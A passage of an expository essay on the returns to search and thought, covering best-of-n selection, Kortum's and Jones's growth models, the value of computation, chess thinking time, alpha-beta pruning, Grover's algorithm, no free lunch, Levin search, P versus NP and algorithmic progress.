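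The same improvement in validity has the same effect as slightly less than doubling the number of attempts at n = 10, and as increasing it about thirtyfold at n = 10,000. This is because validity multiplies the whole expected maximum, while each further attempt adds less to it. A searcher who already tries many candidates therefore has the most to gain from judging them better.

Even a good evaluator seldom picks the best candidate from a large pool. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, points out that for any correlation below 1, the chance that the top scorer on one measure is also the top scorer on the other falls towards zero as the pool grows. But the chosen candidate is still well above average, by an amount the formula gives, so the harm is smaller than it may seem.

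The formula depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose quality is normally distributed but the evaluator occasionally makes enormous errors, as a program with a rare bug might. Once the pool is large enough, the top scores will come mostly from those errors, and further attempts will lower the winner's expected quality towards the average. A heavy tail helps a searcher only when it is in the distribution of candidates' quality and she can recognise the exceptional ones.

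### Other routes to logarithmic returns

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post, asks whether thinking longer about a decision, without gathering new data, follows the same pattern. Its author's intuition is that a plan made in a day beats one made in five minutes, but that a century of planning would barely improve on a year. The post describes repeated sampling as one of several possible reasons.

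A planner who considers b options at each of d steps has b^d sequences to examine, so N evaluations let her look log N/log b steps ahead. At b = 10, a million evaluations cover six steps, and the seventh needs nine million more. If each step adds the same amount to the quality of the plan, returns are logarithmic. With a heuristic that leaves only three options per step, a million evaluations cover about 12.6 steps, but returns are still logarithmic because each further tenfold increase in evaluations adds the same 2.1 steps.

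The result depends mostly on the assumption that each step adds an equal gain. In chess, looking eight moves ahead may show nothing useful, while looking nine ahead reveals a forced mate. In other problems, planning the later steps may be worth almost nothing, because the planner will have new information before she reaches them.

Forecasting gives a similar result in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by only about 20 days. But according to the post, precision isn't quite the same as computation, and a longer forecast doesn't necessarily improve a plan in proportion. Someone who can control the system may not need the forecast.

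Returns can also fall faster than logarithmically. Suppose a researcher ranks her lines of inquiry by promise, and each is worth a tenth of the one before. If the first is worth 1, the whole infinite list is worth about 1.11, so almost nothing remains after the first two or three. By the post's own account, this model largely assumes its conclusion, because a steep decline in promise is one of its premises.

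In the essay *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts that whole fields containing many unlike problems follow a "law of logarithmic returns". One way to derive this is to assume that difficulty is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that as many problems take between one and ten years of work as between ten and a hundred. Each tenfold increase in resources then solves the same number of new problems. He reports supporting data from drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research.

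Cotton-Barratt describes how the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had earlier reasoned in the other direction, inferring logarithmic returns from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. That inference depends on what counts as first-rate. If the standard rises as a field advances, achievements can grow even while the count of first-rate discoveries stays steady.

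Many mechanisms produce the same curve, so we can't tell from its shape which one is at work. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about language models, where a straight line on a logarithmic axis is consistent with both better reasoning and brute force.

### What can beat independent attempts

The limit on the best of n applies to draws from a fixed distribution. A searcher who works in series can instead start each attempt from the best result so far, but this beats independent draws only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. Suppose she tries ten small variations on her current design, whose effects are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Keeping the best one gains her 0.154 on average. If every round offers the same opportunity, she gains 15.4 over 100 rounds, compared with 3.24 from the best of 1,000 independent draws with a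 standard deviation of 1. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain in round t is only 0.154/t, she gains 0.80 over the same 100 rounds.

Finding the answer in few attempts also requires informative tests. A lock that opens only for the right string of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible strings. Someone who learns only whether the lock opened will try about half of them on average. If the lock also shows how many digits are right, she can change one digit at a time and needs at most 21 tests.

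Reusable parts help in a similar way. If she can test the first ten digits separately from the last ten, she can keep the first half once she finds it and then search for the second. She then has at most 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 strings to try, even if each test gives only a pass or fail. In both cases the saving comes from a property of the lock.

Failures can also improve later attempts. *You can't skip exploration* separates three influences on research output: how many experiments a researcher runs, how much she learns from each, and how well she chooses them. The best-of-n formula includes only the first. Suppose she runs ten batches of 1,000 tests, and what she learns from each batch raises the average quality of the next by half a standard deviation. The best result in the tenth batch will average 4.5 + 3.24 = 7.74 standard deviations above the first batch's average, compared with 3.85 for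 the best of 10,000 tests without learning.

### Research as draws from a distribution

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) tries to explain why patenting stayed roughly constant over several decades while the number of industrial researchers rose sharply and productivity kept growing. In Kortum's model, each idea is a random draw of a production technique, and an inventor gets a patent only if the new technique beats the best existing one.

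The 1/n rule explains why the flow of patents can level off while research effort keeps growing. If researchers have already had K ideas for making a product, the next has about a 1/K chance of being patentable. The number of new patents is therefore the number of new ideas divided by K, which is the growth rate of K. When research effort grows at 4% a year, K eventually grows at 4% too, so the flow of patents becomes constant. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as ideas are independent draws and the distribution doesn't change.

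A constant flow of patents produces steady percentage growth in productivity only if the average patent brings the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) proves that only the Pareto distribution meets this condition. The best of K draws from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent β grows as K^(1/β), so productivity grows at the growth rate of K divided by β. With exponential draws, productivity would rise by the same absolute amount each year, and its growth rate would fall toward zero.

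Sustained growth requires a growing number of researchers as well as the Pareto tail. If that number stopped growing, each year's ideas would increase K by a smaller and smaller percentage, and growth would fade in this model too.

Kortum also had trouble finding a value for β that fitted all the data. Econometric estimates of the effect of research on productivity generally implied a β above 10, which means that doubling all past research would raise productivity by less than 7.2%. With such values, the model could match actual spending on research, but industrial research explained only 10% to 20% of productivity growth. When he chose values that matched the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted too much research spending at moderate discount rates.

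One could repair the model by letting past discoveries improve the distribution from which researchers draw, as learning from failures does. But Kortum notes in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that if these spillovers were too strong, the model could no longer explain why patents per researcher had fallen.

### Growth from combinations

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) argues that growth does not require a Pareto tail, because the number of possible ideas can rise fast enough to offset the rarity of good ones when tails are thinner. He treats ideas as recipes. N ingredients give K = 2^N possible recipes, so log K is proportional to N. If recipe quality is exponentially distributed, the best recipe improves in proportion to log K, and therefore to N. If N grows at 2% a year, so does productivity. If quality is normally distributed, the best recipe improves as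 √N, and the same growth in N raises productivity by 1% a year.

Jones derives these rates from a general theorem. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x, and let Z be the best of K draws. Then K·F̄(Z) is at least m exactly when no draw falls in the top m/K of the distribution, which has probability (1 − m/K)^K. As K grows, this probability approaches e^(−m) for every continuous distribution. So F̄(Z) is about 1/K, with some random variation, and the shape of the tail determines how much Z rises as K grows. The table shows how many ideas each kind of tail requires.

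| Upper tail | Best of K ideas grows roughly as | What steady percentage growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(log K) | log K grows exponentially |
| Exponential | log K | log K grows exponentially |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 log K) | log K grows as the square of time |
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | K grows exponentially |
| Log-Pareto, F̄(x) = 1/log x | e^K | the same number of new ideas each year |

Jones therefore replaces a strong assumption about the tail with one about the number of ideas. His result also doesn't hold for every thin-tailed distribution. In the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, the best of K draws grows only as log log K, so even 2^N recipes don't produce steady percentage growth. With lognormal draws, 2^N recipes would make growth accelerate without limit.

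Patent counts can help compare the two models, because Kortum's model implies a constant flow of record-breaking ideas and Jones's implies an exponentially rising one. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Including foreign inventors, the 2019 total was 390,000. Changes in patent law explain some of the increase, so Jones also looks at a text-based count of "breakthrough" patents. That count rose more than twentyfold over the century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

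The result for earlier decades depends on whether one counts patents by foreign inventors. Kortum left them out because they mostly come from research done abroad, and he found little trend in domestic patenting in the United States, France, Germany or Britain up to 1990. Jones includes them because a country benefits from ideas wherever they originate. The newer data favour Jones's model only if a patent still represents the same kind of advance as it did in 1950.

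Other evidence favours a heavy tail. With a thin tail, the best technique's percentage lead over the second best shrinks as attempts accumulate. Productivity differences between firms would then fade, and so would the profit margins that reward innovation. Jones acknowledges that his model needs a separate explanation for these differences and margins, whereas Pareto draws produce them directly.

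The hardest assumption to accept is that researchers can evaluate all 2^N recipes that N ingredients allow. With 60 ingredients, at one recipe a second, that would take 37 billion years, and a 61st ingredient would double the time. If the number of recipes they evaluate grows only as fast as the population, growth fades again when tails are thin. Jones replies that people can discard most combinations at once, such as chicken ice cream, and that chess grandmasters find good moves among vast numbers of possibilities. That may be true, but growth then depends on a heuristic that has to improve forever. If researchers can study only a fixed number of recipes closely, the share they discard without study must get closer to 100% with every new ingredient.

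How realistic this is depends on how the recipes are related. Jones assumes that their qualities are independent, and leaves correlation between recipes with shared ingredients to later work. If their qualities were independent, a researcher would learn nothing about one recipe from testing others, and so couldn't rule out any recipe without testing it. At the opposite extreme, suppose each ingredient changes a recipe's quality by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the recipe. A researcher could then test a base recipe, add each ingredient to it in turn, and identify the best of all 2^N combinations after N + 1 tests.

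## When is it worth thinking longer before acting?

Someone who rejects chicken ice cream at a glance saves both the time to taste it and the time to think about it. Most decisions are harder, and time spent thinking about one is not available for another. A searcher should therefore keep thinking only while it is likely to improve her decision enough to justify the time.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. A person with Type I rationality chooses the action with the highest expected value, as if working out which one that is took no time or effort. A person with Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account. A chess player who moves before examining every possible continuation makes a mistake by the Type I standard, but trying to examine them all would be a mistake by the Type II standard. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting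 Computations*, trace the underlying idea to 1968, when Good and J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision.

Herbert Simon had already described a simpler way to limit how much one thinks, which he called *satisficing*. The searcher sets an aspiration level, the standard she considers good enough, and takes the first option that meets it. She raises the level if good options turn out to be common and lowers it if they are rare.

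A reservation price also ends a search at a threshold, but to calculate one, the searcher has to know what each look costs and how the options are distributed. A rough threshold can do nearly as well. In the earlier example, where offers are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and each costs $2 to see, the best threshold of $80 leaves her $80 on average. A threshold of $60 leaves her $75, so she should settle for the rough one if working out the exact figure would take more than $5 of her time. Aiming too high is more dangerous, because with a threshold of $98 she would see 50 offers and lose $1 on average. A satisficer therefore has to lower her threshold when a search goes badly.

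### The value of a computation

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the comparison of costs and benefits a precise form. Let μᵢ be the searcher's current estimate of what action i is worth. If she acts now, she takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a computation costs c and would change her estimates to μᵢ′. If she acts straight after it, the value of the computation is

E[max μᵢ′] − max μᵢ − c,

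where E averages over the results the computation might give.

Thinking longer before acting is worthwhile only if the result might change what you do. Suppose a chemist can make compound A, which she expects to be worth $60, or compound B, which she expects to be worth $50. A $2 simulation would show that B is worth either $80 or $20, with equal probability. She would make B if it showed $80 and A if it showed $20, for an average of $70, so the simulation has a net value of 70 − 60 − 2 = $8. If it could only show that B is worth $58 or $42, she would make A either way, and the $2 would be wasted even though she is unsure about B.

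Which option is worth examining first therefore depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and the third is a fallback of known value. Examining either of the first two costs 0.2. If the fallback is worth 0, the searcher should start by examining the first option, which gives her 1.05 on average, compared with 1.01 if she starts with the second. If the fallback is worth 1, she should start with the second, which gives her 1.20 compared with 1.14. No fixed ranking works in general, because the searcher can take an option she hasn't examined, as in Doval's example of choosing a school.

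Hay and colleagues prove that under the best plan, the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If learning everything for free would be worth $10 and each computation costs 50 cents, the limit is 20 on average. A particular decision can still take more computations, and can even cost more than it is worth. This can happen if favourable and unfavourable results keep cancelling out. After each cancellation, the searcher has spent money but knows as little as she did at the start, so if the first computation was worth its price, the next one is too.

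### Why thinking one step ahead stops too early

The searcher can find the full value of a computation only by considering every later computation it might lead to. As a shortcut, Russell and Wefald proposed assuming that she will do at most one more computation before acting. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever she should keep thinking under this assumption, she should also keep thinking under the best plan. However, the assumption can lead her to stop too soon.

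Suppose one of two options is better, and a searcher compares them by imagining how things might turn out. Each imagined outcome, or sample, independently favours the better option with probability 0.7, and she chooses the option that most samples favour. With one sample, she is right 70% of the time. A second sample doesn't improve her accuracy, because if it agrees with the first, she keeps her choice, and if it disagrees, the options are tied and she has no reason to switch. A third sample can break the tie, which raises her accuracy to 78.4%.

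Suppose a right choice is worth $10 more than a wrong one and each sample costs 10 cents. The one-step rule, which considers only the next sample, stops after the first because the second would gain nothing. But the second and third together would gain 84 cents and cost only 20.

The same thing happened when Hay and colleagues simulated choices among 25 options. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice. A better rule allowed for any number of further computations, as long as they were all about the same option.

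They also tested a related estimate in Go on a small 9×9 board. Their program stopped simulating games when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. It won up to 64% of its games against a version that used UCT, a standard method of allocating simulations. The gain was largest with medium budgets. With a small budget, stopping early led to poor moves, and with a large one, the saved simulations added little to later moves.

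### How many samples before acting?

Often the main drawback of thinking longer is that it leaves less time for other decisions. Suppose the searcher faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, and each sample takes one second. The table shows how many right choices she makes per hour if acting on each decision takes 10 seconds or 100.

| Samples per decision | Share of choices that are right | Right choices per hour, acting takes 10 seconds | Right choices per hour, acting takes 100 seconds |
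|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 229 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 78% | 217 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 84% | 201 | 28.7 |
| 11 | 92% | 158 | 29.9 |
| 15 | 95% | 137 | 29.7 |

One sample is best when acting takes 10 seconds, and eleven are best when it takes 100 seconds. In research, acting usually means running a test, so a programmer whose tests finish in seconds should think briefly and try things, while a chemist whose experiments take a week should think for much longer. The chemist needn't get the amount of thinking exactly right, since even in the 100-second case, any odd number of samples from 7 to 17 comes within 2% of the best rate.

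She can do better still if she decides when to stop based on the samples she has seen. If she continues until one option leads by four, she is right 96.7% of the time and needs only 9.3 samples on average. In the 100-second case, that gives her 31.8 right choices per hour. The stopping rule that Kalayci and colleagues designed for language models saves computation in a similar way.

People face the same problem when they decide how much reasoning to allow a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A rule that stopped the model whenever one more step was unlikely to change its answer could cut it off halfway through finding an error.

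The example is adapted from *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which tries to explain why people often seem to decide after considering only one or two possibilities. In the paper's model, a person draws samples from her own beliefs, so no amount of sampling can make her more accurate than those beliefs allow. If she has good reason to give one option a 70% chance of being right, even endless sampling leaves her right only 70% of the time. This limit reduces the return to thought, and in the 100-second case it lowers the best number of samples from eleven to seven.

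Vul and colleagues then let the odds vary from one decision to the next, with every probability equally likely. A person who guesses is right half the time, and one who makes full use of her beliefs is right 75% of the time. Using a single sample raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, which is two-thirds of the possible gain. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns, one sample is best until acting takes about ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes carry no penalty, the best number of samples stays at zero or one until acting takes about 25 times as long. More flexible stopping rules led to nearly the same number of samples.

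These results show that quick decisions can be sensible. Showing that people who decide quickly also choose well would require knowing how long each sample takes them. The argument also requires that another decision is waiting, so someone with a single important choice and nothing else to do should take more samples.

### Deciding how long to think

Choosing how long to think also takes thought, so a person could ask whether that choice deserves any thought, then whether this new question does, and so on without end. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, point out that deliberating about how to direct the mind uses up the same resources one wants to direct. Suppose checking whether a problem deserves more thought takes $1 worth of time, and one check in ten prevents $5 of wasted effort. The check saves 50 cents on average, which is less than the time it takes is worth, so it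 isn't worth doing.

At some point a searcher has to follow a rule without stopping to evaluate it. The rule needn't be arbitrary, because she or someone else can work it out beforehand and use it for many decisions. That work is done only once, like training a predictive model. A program can also learn a rule from practice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a method that uses a lower and an upper limit on the benefit of a computation, before subtracting the effort it takes. The benefit is at least that of doing the one computation and then acting, because the searcher can always stop there, and at most the value of perfect information. These limits make a good rule much easier to learn.

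People seem to rely on automatic signals to decide when to think longer. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein describe boredom, curiosity and the feeling of mental effort as ways of directing attention without much deliberation. Practice also helps chess experts see the relative strength of positions, so they can save slow calculation for the most promising lines. But a rule learned from past problems may suit a new one badly, a particular risk in discovery, where the problem is often unlike any the searcher has met.

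### How people spend their thinking time

Online chess provides a large record of how long people think. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They measured the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing the move that the chess program Stockfish chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a search 15 levels deep. The benefit was the difference between the two moves' estimated chances of winning, as judged by the deeper search.

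Players took longer to move when thinking was more beneficial. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, or roughly 1% of the starting time in both. The relationship was weak, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 within each player's games, though it was modestly stronger among better players.

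A player can't know in advance whether thinking will change her mind. The researchers therefore also estimated the expected benefit of thinking longer, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the deeper search confirmed the first choice, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher.

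Russek and colleagues measured how much a player's chance of winning fell as her clock ran down. Each further second lowered it more than the one before, especially when little time was left. A player who took these losses into account would think longer as the benefit of thinking rose, but each further rise in the benefit would add less time. Real players did the same. She would also speed up as her clock ran down. Real players responded less to the clock than she would, and were slowest when they had a medium amount of time left.

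So players adjust in the right direction, but that doesn't show they think for the right length of time. Anyone who thinks until she feels confident will take longer over close decisions, even if she never considers whether the time would be better used elsewhere. How much the extra time helps is also hard to infer from such records. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), which covers more than 80,000 moves by professional players, notes that several mechanisms link speed and quality in opposite directions. Thinking can improve a move, for example, but players may think longest in positions where they are most likely to go wrong.

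Researchers can observe the steps of planning more directly in laboratory experiments. In *Rational use of cognitive resources*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) had people plan by clicking to reveal information, with each click representing a step of thought. People adapted their planning to the situation broadly as an optimal planner would, and no single heuristic explained their behaviour as well as the optimal model did. They also departed from the optimum in systematic ways, which the researchers suggest may come from mental limits missing from the model.

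### Does higher pay buy better thinking?

If people weigh the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes, higher pay should make them think harder. *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether higher pay also helps people discover a rule. The study used eight cards with objects that differed in shape, size and colour, and a hidden rule divided the cards into two groups of four. Participants saw one card at a time, guessed its group and learned whether they were right. After 16 or 32 guesses, they took a test on all eight cards.

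Five experiments with 957 people in total found no clear effect of pay on test scores or response times. In the first, a perfect score earned a 6.25%, 50% or 100% chance of winning $10. In the fifth, each correct answer above the four expected from guessing earned either 2 cents or $1.23.

In a sixth experiment, 200 people could see the rule on the screen and had to say which group had more of the 24 cards on display. When an answer was worth more, they took longer over it but did only slightly better for the extra effort. Osborn Popp and colleagues cite a similar result by Benjamin Enke and colleagues, who found that incentives lengthened response times but only weakly reduced biases in decision-making.

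The evidence that pay has no effect on discovery is weaker than five null results might suggest. In the fifth experiment, the data favoured no effect over an improvement by factors of 5.0, 1.6 and 3.0 for the three types of rule, and 1.6 is hardly evidence. No bonus exceeded $10, and a much larger one might have worked. Participants also didn't respond more slowly when the stakes were higher, so the experiments don't show whether extra thought would have helped.

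Every participant saw the right answer for each card at least twice, so they had enough information to score perfectly by memorising eight answers. Osborn Popp and colleagues suggest that the limit may be working memory, which people need to combine what they have seen into a rule, and which higher pay may not expand.

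## How much search can cleverness save in principle?

A searcher who can't think any harder may still find a better method. Mathematicians have proved how much work the best method saves on some problems, and that no method saves any work on others. Each proof depends on exact assumptions about what the searcher knows.

### Looking ahead in a game

A chess program looks ahead by considering its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. If each position offers b moves, a number called the branching factor, then looking d moves ahead leads to b^d final positions, counting each player's move separately. The program scores them all, assumes each side will choose its best move, and works backward to find its own. Chess has a branching factor of about 35, so the program must score about 1.5 million positions to look four moves ahead and 2.25 trillion to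 look eight.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees at least a draw. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins for the opponent. It can drop B immediately, because the opponent's other replies can't make B any better.

The most that pruning can save depends on what it takes to prove that a position is worth exactly v. One half of the proof shows that the program can get at least v, which requires one good move at each of its own turns and an examination of every reply. The other half shows that the opponent can keep the program from getting more than v, which requires one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and an examination of every move by the program. If d is even, each half involves b^(d/2) final positions. The halves share one position, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1.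 Looking eight moves ahead then takes about 3 million positions, only twice as many as looking four ahead without pruning. The number of positions still grows exponentially, but looking two moves further multiplies it by 35 instead of 1,225.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that no method can examine fewer positions than alpha-beta search does in its best case, if the game tree has the same depth and branching factor throughout. To reach this minimum, the program must examine the best move first. If it always examines the worst move first, it saves nothing. A program that already knew the best move wouldn't need to search, so in practice programs guess the order from shallower searches and from rules such as trying captures early.

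These guesses work well. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) examined tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*. In positions where one good move was enough to end the analysis, the first move tried was usually good enough at least 90% of the time, though only about 75% of the time near the bottom of the Othello tree. In earlier measurements, four chess programs had searched 1.2 to 2.2 times as much as the supposed minimum.

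But the programs had more room for improvement than these figures suggest. In chess, the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, and a program that remembers positions needn't analyse them again. This reduced the minimum by a factor of four in chess at a depth of nine moves, and by a factor of nine in checkers at a depth of 15. Plaat and colleagues also found that programs could often refute a move with less search, for example with a series of checks that leaves the opponent few replies. Knuth and Moore's proof is still correct, but it applies to trees in which every position is new and has the same number of moves.

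### Searching without any structure

The earlier lock with 20 binary digits offers no structure to exploit if it shows only whether it has opened. When every string is equally likely to be correct, no order of trying them is better than another. Finding one marked item among N by testing them one at a time takes about N/2 tests on average, or 524,288 for the lock.

A quantum computer can do better because it can test a weighted combination of all N candidates at once. A measurement then yields one candidate, with a probability equal to the square of its weight. The weights start at 1/√N, so measuring immediately would give the right candidate with probability only 1/N. Each step of Grover's search algorithm uses one test and at first raises the right candidate's weight by about 2/√N. After a small number of steps k, the chance of success is about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for k ordinary tests.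 Success is nearly certain after about (π/4)√N steps, or 804 for the lock.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that quantum search without structure always needs on the order of √N tests. Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that, for any given number of tests up to that point, no method has a higher chance of success than Grover's algorithm. Running machines in parallel also speeds up quantum search less than ordinary search. A hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one, so together they run ten times as many tests.

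Grover's algorithm and alpha-beta pruning both reduce the work to roughly its square root, though for unrelated reasons. Every two binary digits added to the lock still double the number of quantum steps. Quantum computers can do much better when a problem has structure they can use. Shor's algorithm, for example, factors large numbers in time that grows only as a power of the number of digits.

### No free lunch

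Tests often give a score instead of a pass or fail, and a searcher might hope to use the early scores to choose later candidates. The no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, states when this can't help. Take a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and a function f that gives each candidate its score. A search method chooses each new candidate on the basis of the results so far and never repeats a test. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any sequence s of m scores,

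Σ P(s | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(s | f, m, a₂),

where P is the probability that the method's first m tests produce the scores s, and both sums run over every possible function f. So if all functions count equally, every method does equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the scores it finds. The reason is that, whatever scores the searcher has seen, the functions that fit them divide equally among all possible scores for the next candidate.

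For example, suppose three candidates stand in a row, and each is either good or bad. Ann and Beth both test the one on the left first. If it is good, Ann tests the middle one next, and if it is bad, she tests the one on the right. Beth does the opposite. There are eight possible arrangements, and each searcher's second test finds a good candidate in four of them. If we rule out the two arrangements in which the middle candidate differs from both of the others, neighbours tend to be alike, and Ann's second test succeeds in four of the remaining six arrangements while Beth's succeeds in only two.

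The standard reply to the theorem is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. A list of passes and fails for a million candidates takes a million bits, and fewer than one such list in 1,000 can be compressed by more than ten bits. Almost all the lists the theorem averages over therefore have no useful pattern. In chemistry, by contrast, similar molecules tend to behave alike, so a few rules can predict many results.

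The reply is right, but the searcher still has to learn from experience or theory which method suits a particular field. The theorem also counts only tests, so two methods it treats as equal can require very different amounts of thinking.

### Searching for a program

A searcher who can check solutions but doesn't know how to find them could search for a program that finds them. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to try all programs at once. Each program of l bits gets a share 2^(−l) of the running time, so shorter programs get more. If some program of l bits would find a solution and check it in t steps, Levin's search finds a solution within about 2^l × t steps.

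Each bit of the program that the searcher already knows halves the search time, so knowing ten bits cuts it by a factor of 1,024. Suppose the unknown part of a program is 40 bits long and the program runs for 1,000 steps. At a billion steps a second, Levin's search could take almost 13 days. If the searcher knows enough about the problem to reduce the unknown part to 30 bits, the search takes at most 18 minutes.

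The formula also shows when blind search would find a clever program before a crude one. A clever program is usually longer but faster than a brute-force one. If it needs 20 more bits, it has to run about a million times faster to be found first. A searcher who already knows the clever method avoids this extra search.

As problems get larger, the running time of Levin's search grows no faster than that of the best program for the job, because the factor 2^l depends on the program's length in bits, l, and not on the size of the problem. But for a program of only 100 bytes, or 800 bits, that factor is about 10^241, so a method with the best possible growth rate can still be useless.

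### What P versus NP would settle

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check efficiently. The best-known open question in computer science is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that a computer can efficiently find a solution whenever it can efficiently check one.

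The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient method for any one of them would give efficient methods for all of them. One example is satisfiability, which involves deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. Another is the travelling salesman problem, which involves deciding whether a route through a set of cities can be shorter than a given length.

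Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. According to *The Quantum Frontier* (2012), they also doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, although proving that they can't would also prove that P ≠ NP. *Theory of quantum computation* reports a widespread belief that these problems are hard because solving them amounts to unstructured search. Bennett and colleagues cautioned, however, that their square-root limit doesn't rule out a fast quantum method that uses a problem's structure.

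If P = NP, cleverness could in principle replace nearly all brute force on problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Levin's search would already be efficient whenever a solution exists, though it would take too long to run in practice. An efficient method could also be impractical if its running time grew as, say, the hundredth power of the problem's size.

If P ≠ NP, every efficient method fails on some instances of each NP-complete problem. That would not establish how common those instances are or whether anyone needs to solve them. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives practical examples. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Another program solved a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. It never had to undo a guess, so the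 problem was evidently not hard despite its size.

Approximation doesn't always make a problem easy. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always come within any fixed percentage of the shortest route when the distances between cities can be any numbers, though efficient methods can come as close as desired for cities on a flat map. Typical cases aren't always easy either, since much of modern encryption depends on problems that seem hard for almost all randomly chosen numbers.

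Biologists face a similar problem when they line up related genes or proteins to see where they differ. Finding the best alignment of many sequences is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but the program in Schroedl's *An Improved Search Algorithm for Optimal Multiple-Sequence Alignment* (2005) solved all but two of the problems in one standard test set exactly. It uses a lower limit on the penalty for completing each partial alignment to skip those that cannot lead to the best one. Comparing larger groups of sequences gives a better limit and rules out more alignments, but Schroedl warns that calculating it can take more time than it saves.

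### Better algorithms or faster computers?

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president claimed that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the supporting data came only from linear programming, a method that businesses use to choose quantities such as production levels under fixed limits. Running an old program and a new one on the same computer separates the two sources of progress, but the result depends on which problems the programs solve.

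Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at a wider range of problems, including satisfiability, and found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Six fields are still a small sample, and it may favour areas where people had noticed progress.

Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where all the algorithms in a family solve the same problem. To exclude the effect of faster hardware, they compared the number of steps that old and new algorithms need for a problem of the same size, which doesn't depend on the computer. They then compared the yearly improvement with the yearly gain in a standard measure of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

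One of these problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander described a brute-force method that adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He soon reduced this to n², and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes about n. It goes through the list once and keeps track of the largest sum of any run ending at the current number. For a million numbers, brute force takes about a trillion times as many steps as Kadane's method. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would take about 80 years to become a trillion times faster. No exact method can do much better than Kadane's, because any exact method has to read every number.

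Such gains are far from typical, as the table shows.

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement in algorithms | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Over 40 years, these median rates would multiply speed by about 10, 270 and 19,000. Just under half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a new method replaced exponential growth with polynomial growth. The median family overtook hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

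The survey covers only exact algorithms and their worst-case performance, so it misses much of what makes programs useful. The simplex method for linear programming, for example, can be very slow in the worst case but usually works well in practice. The survey can also overstate progress. One famous group of methods for multiplying matrices saves steps only when the matrices are impractically large, and Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. They could check for this problem in 65% of algorithm families, where it made little difference.

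Gains from algorithms may also be harder to separate from gains in hardware than they seem. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* conjectures that faster computers let researchers try more ideas for algorithms. If so, some of the cleverness depended on brute force. The essay predicts that progress in algorithms should continue for parallel machines but slow for serial ones, because gains in serial hardware have slowed.

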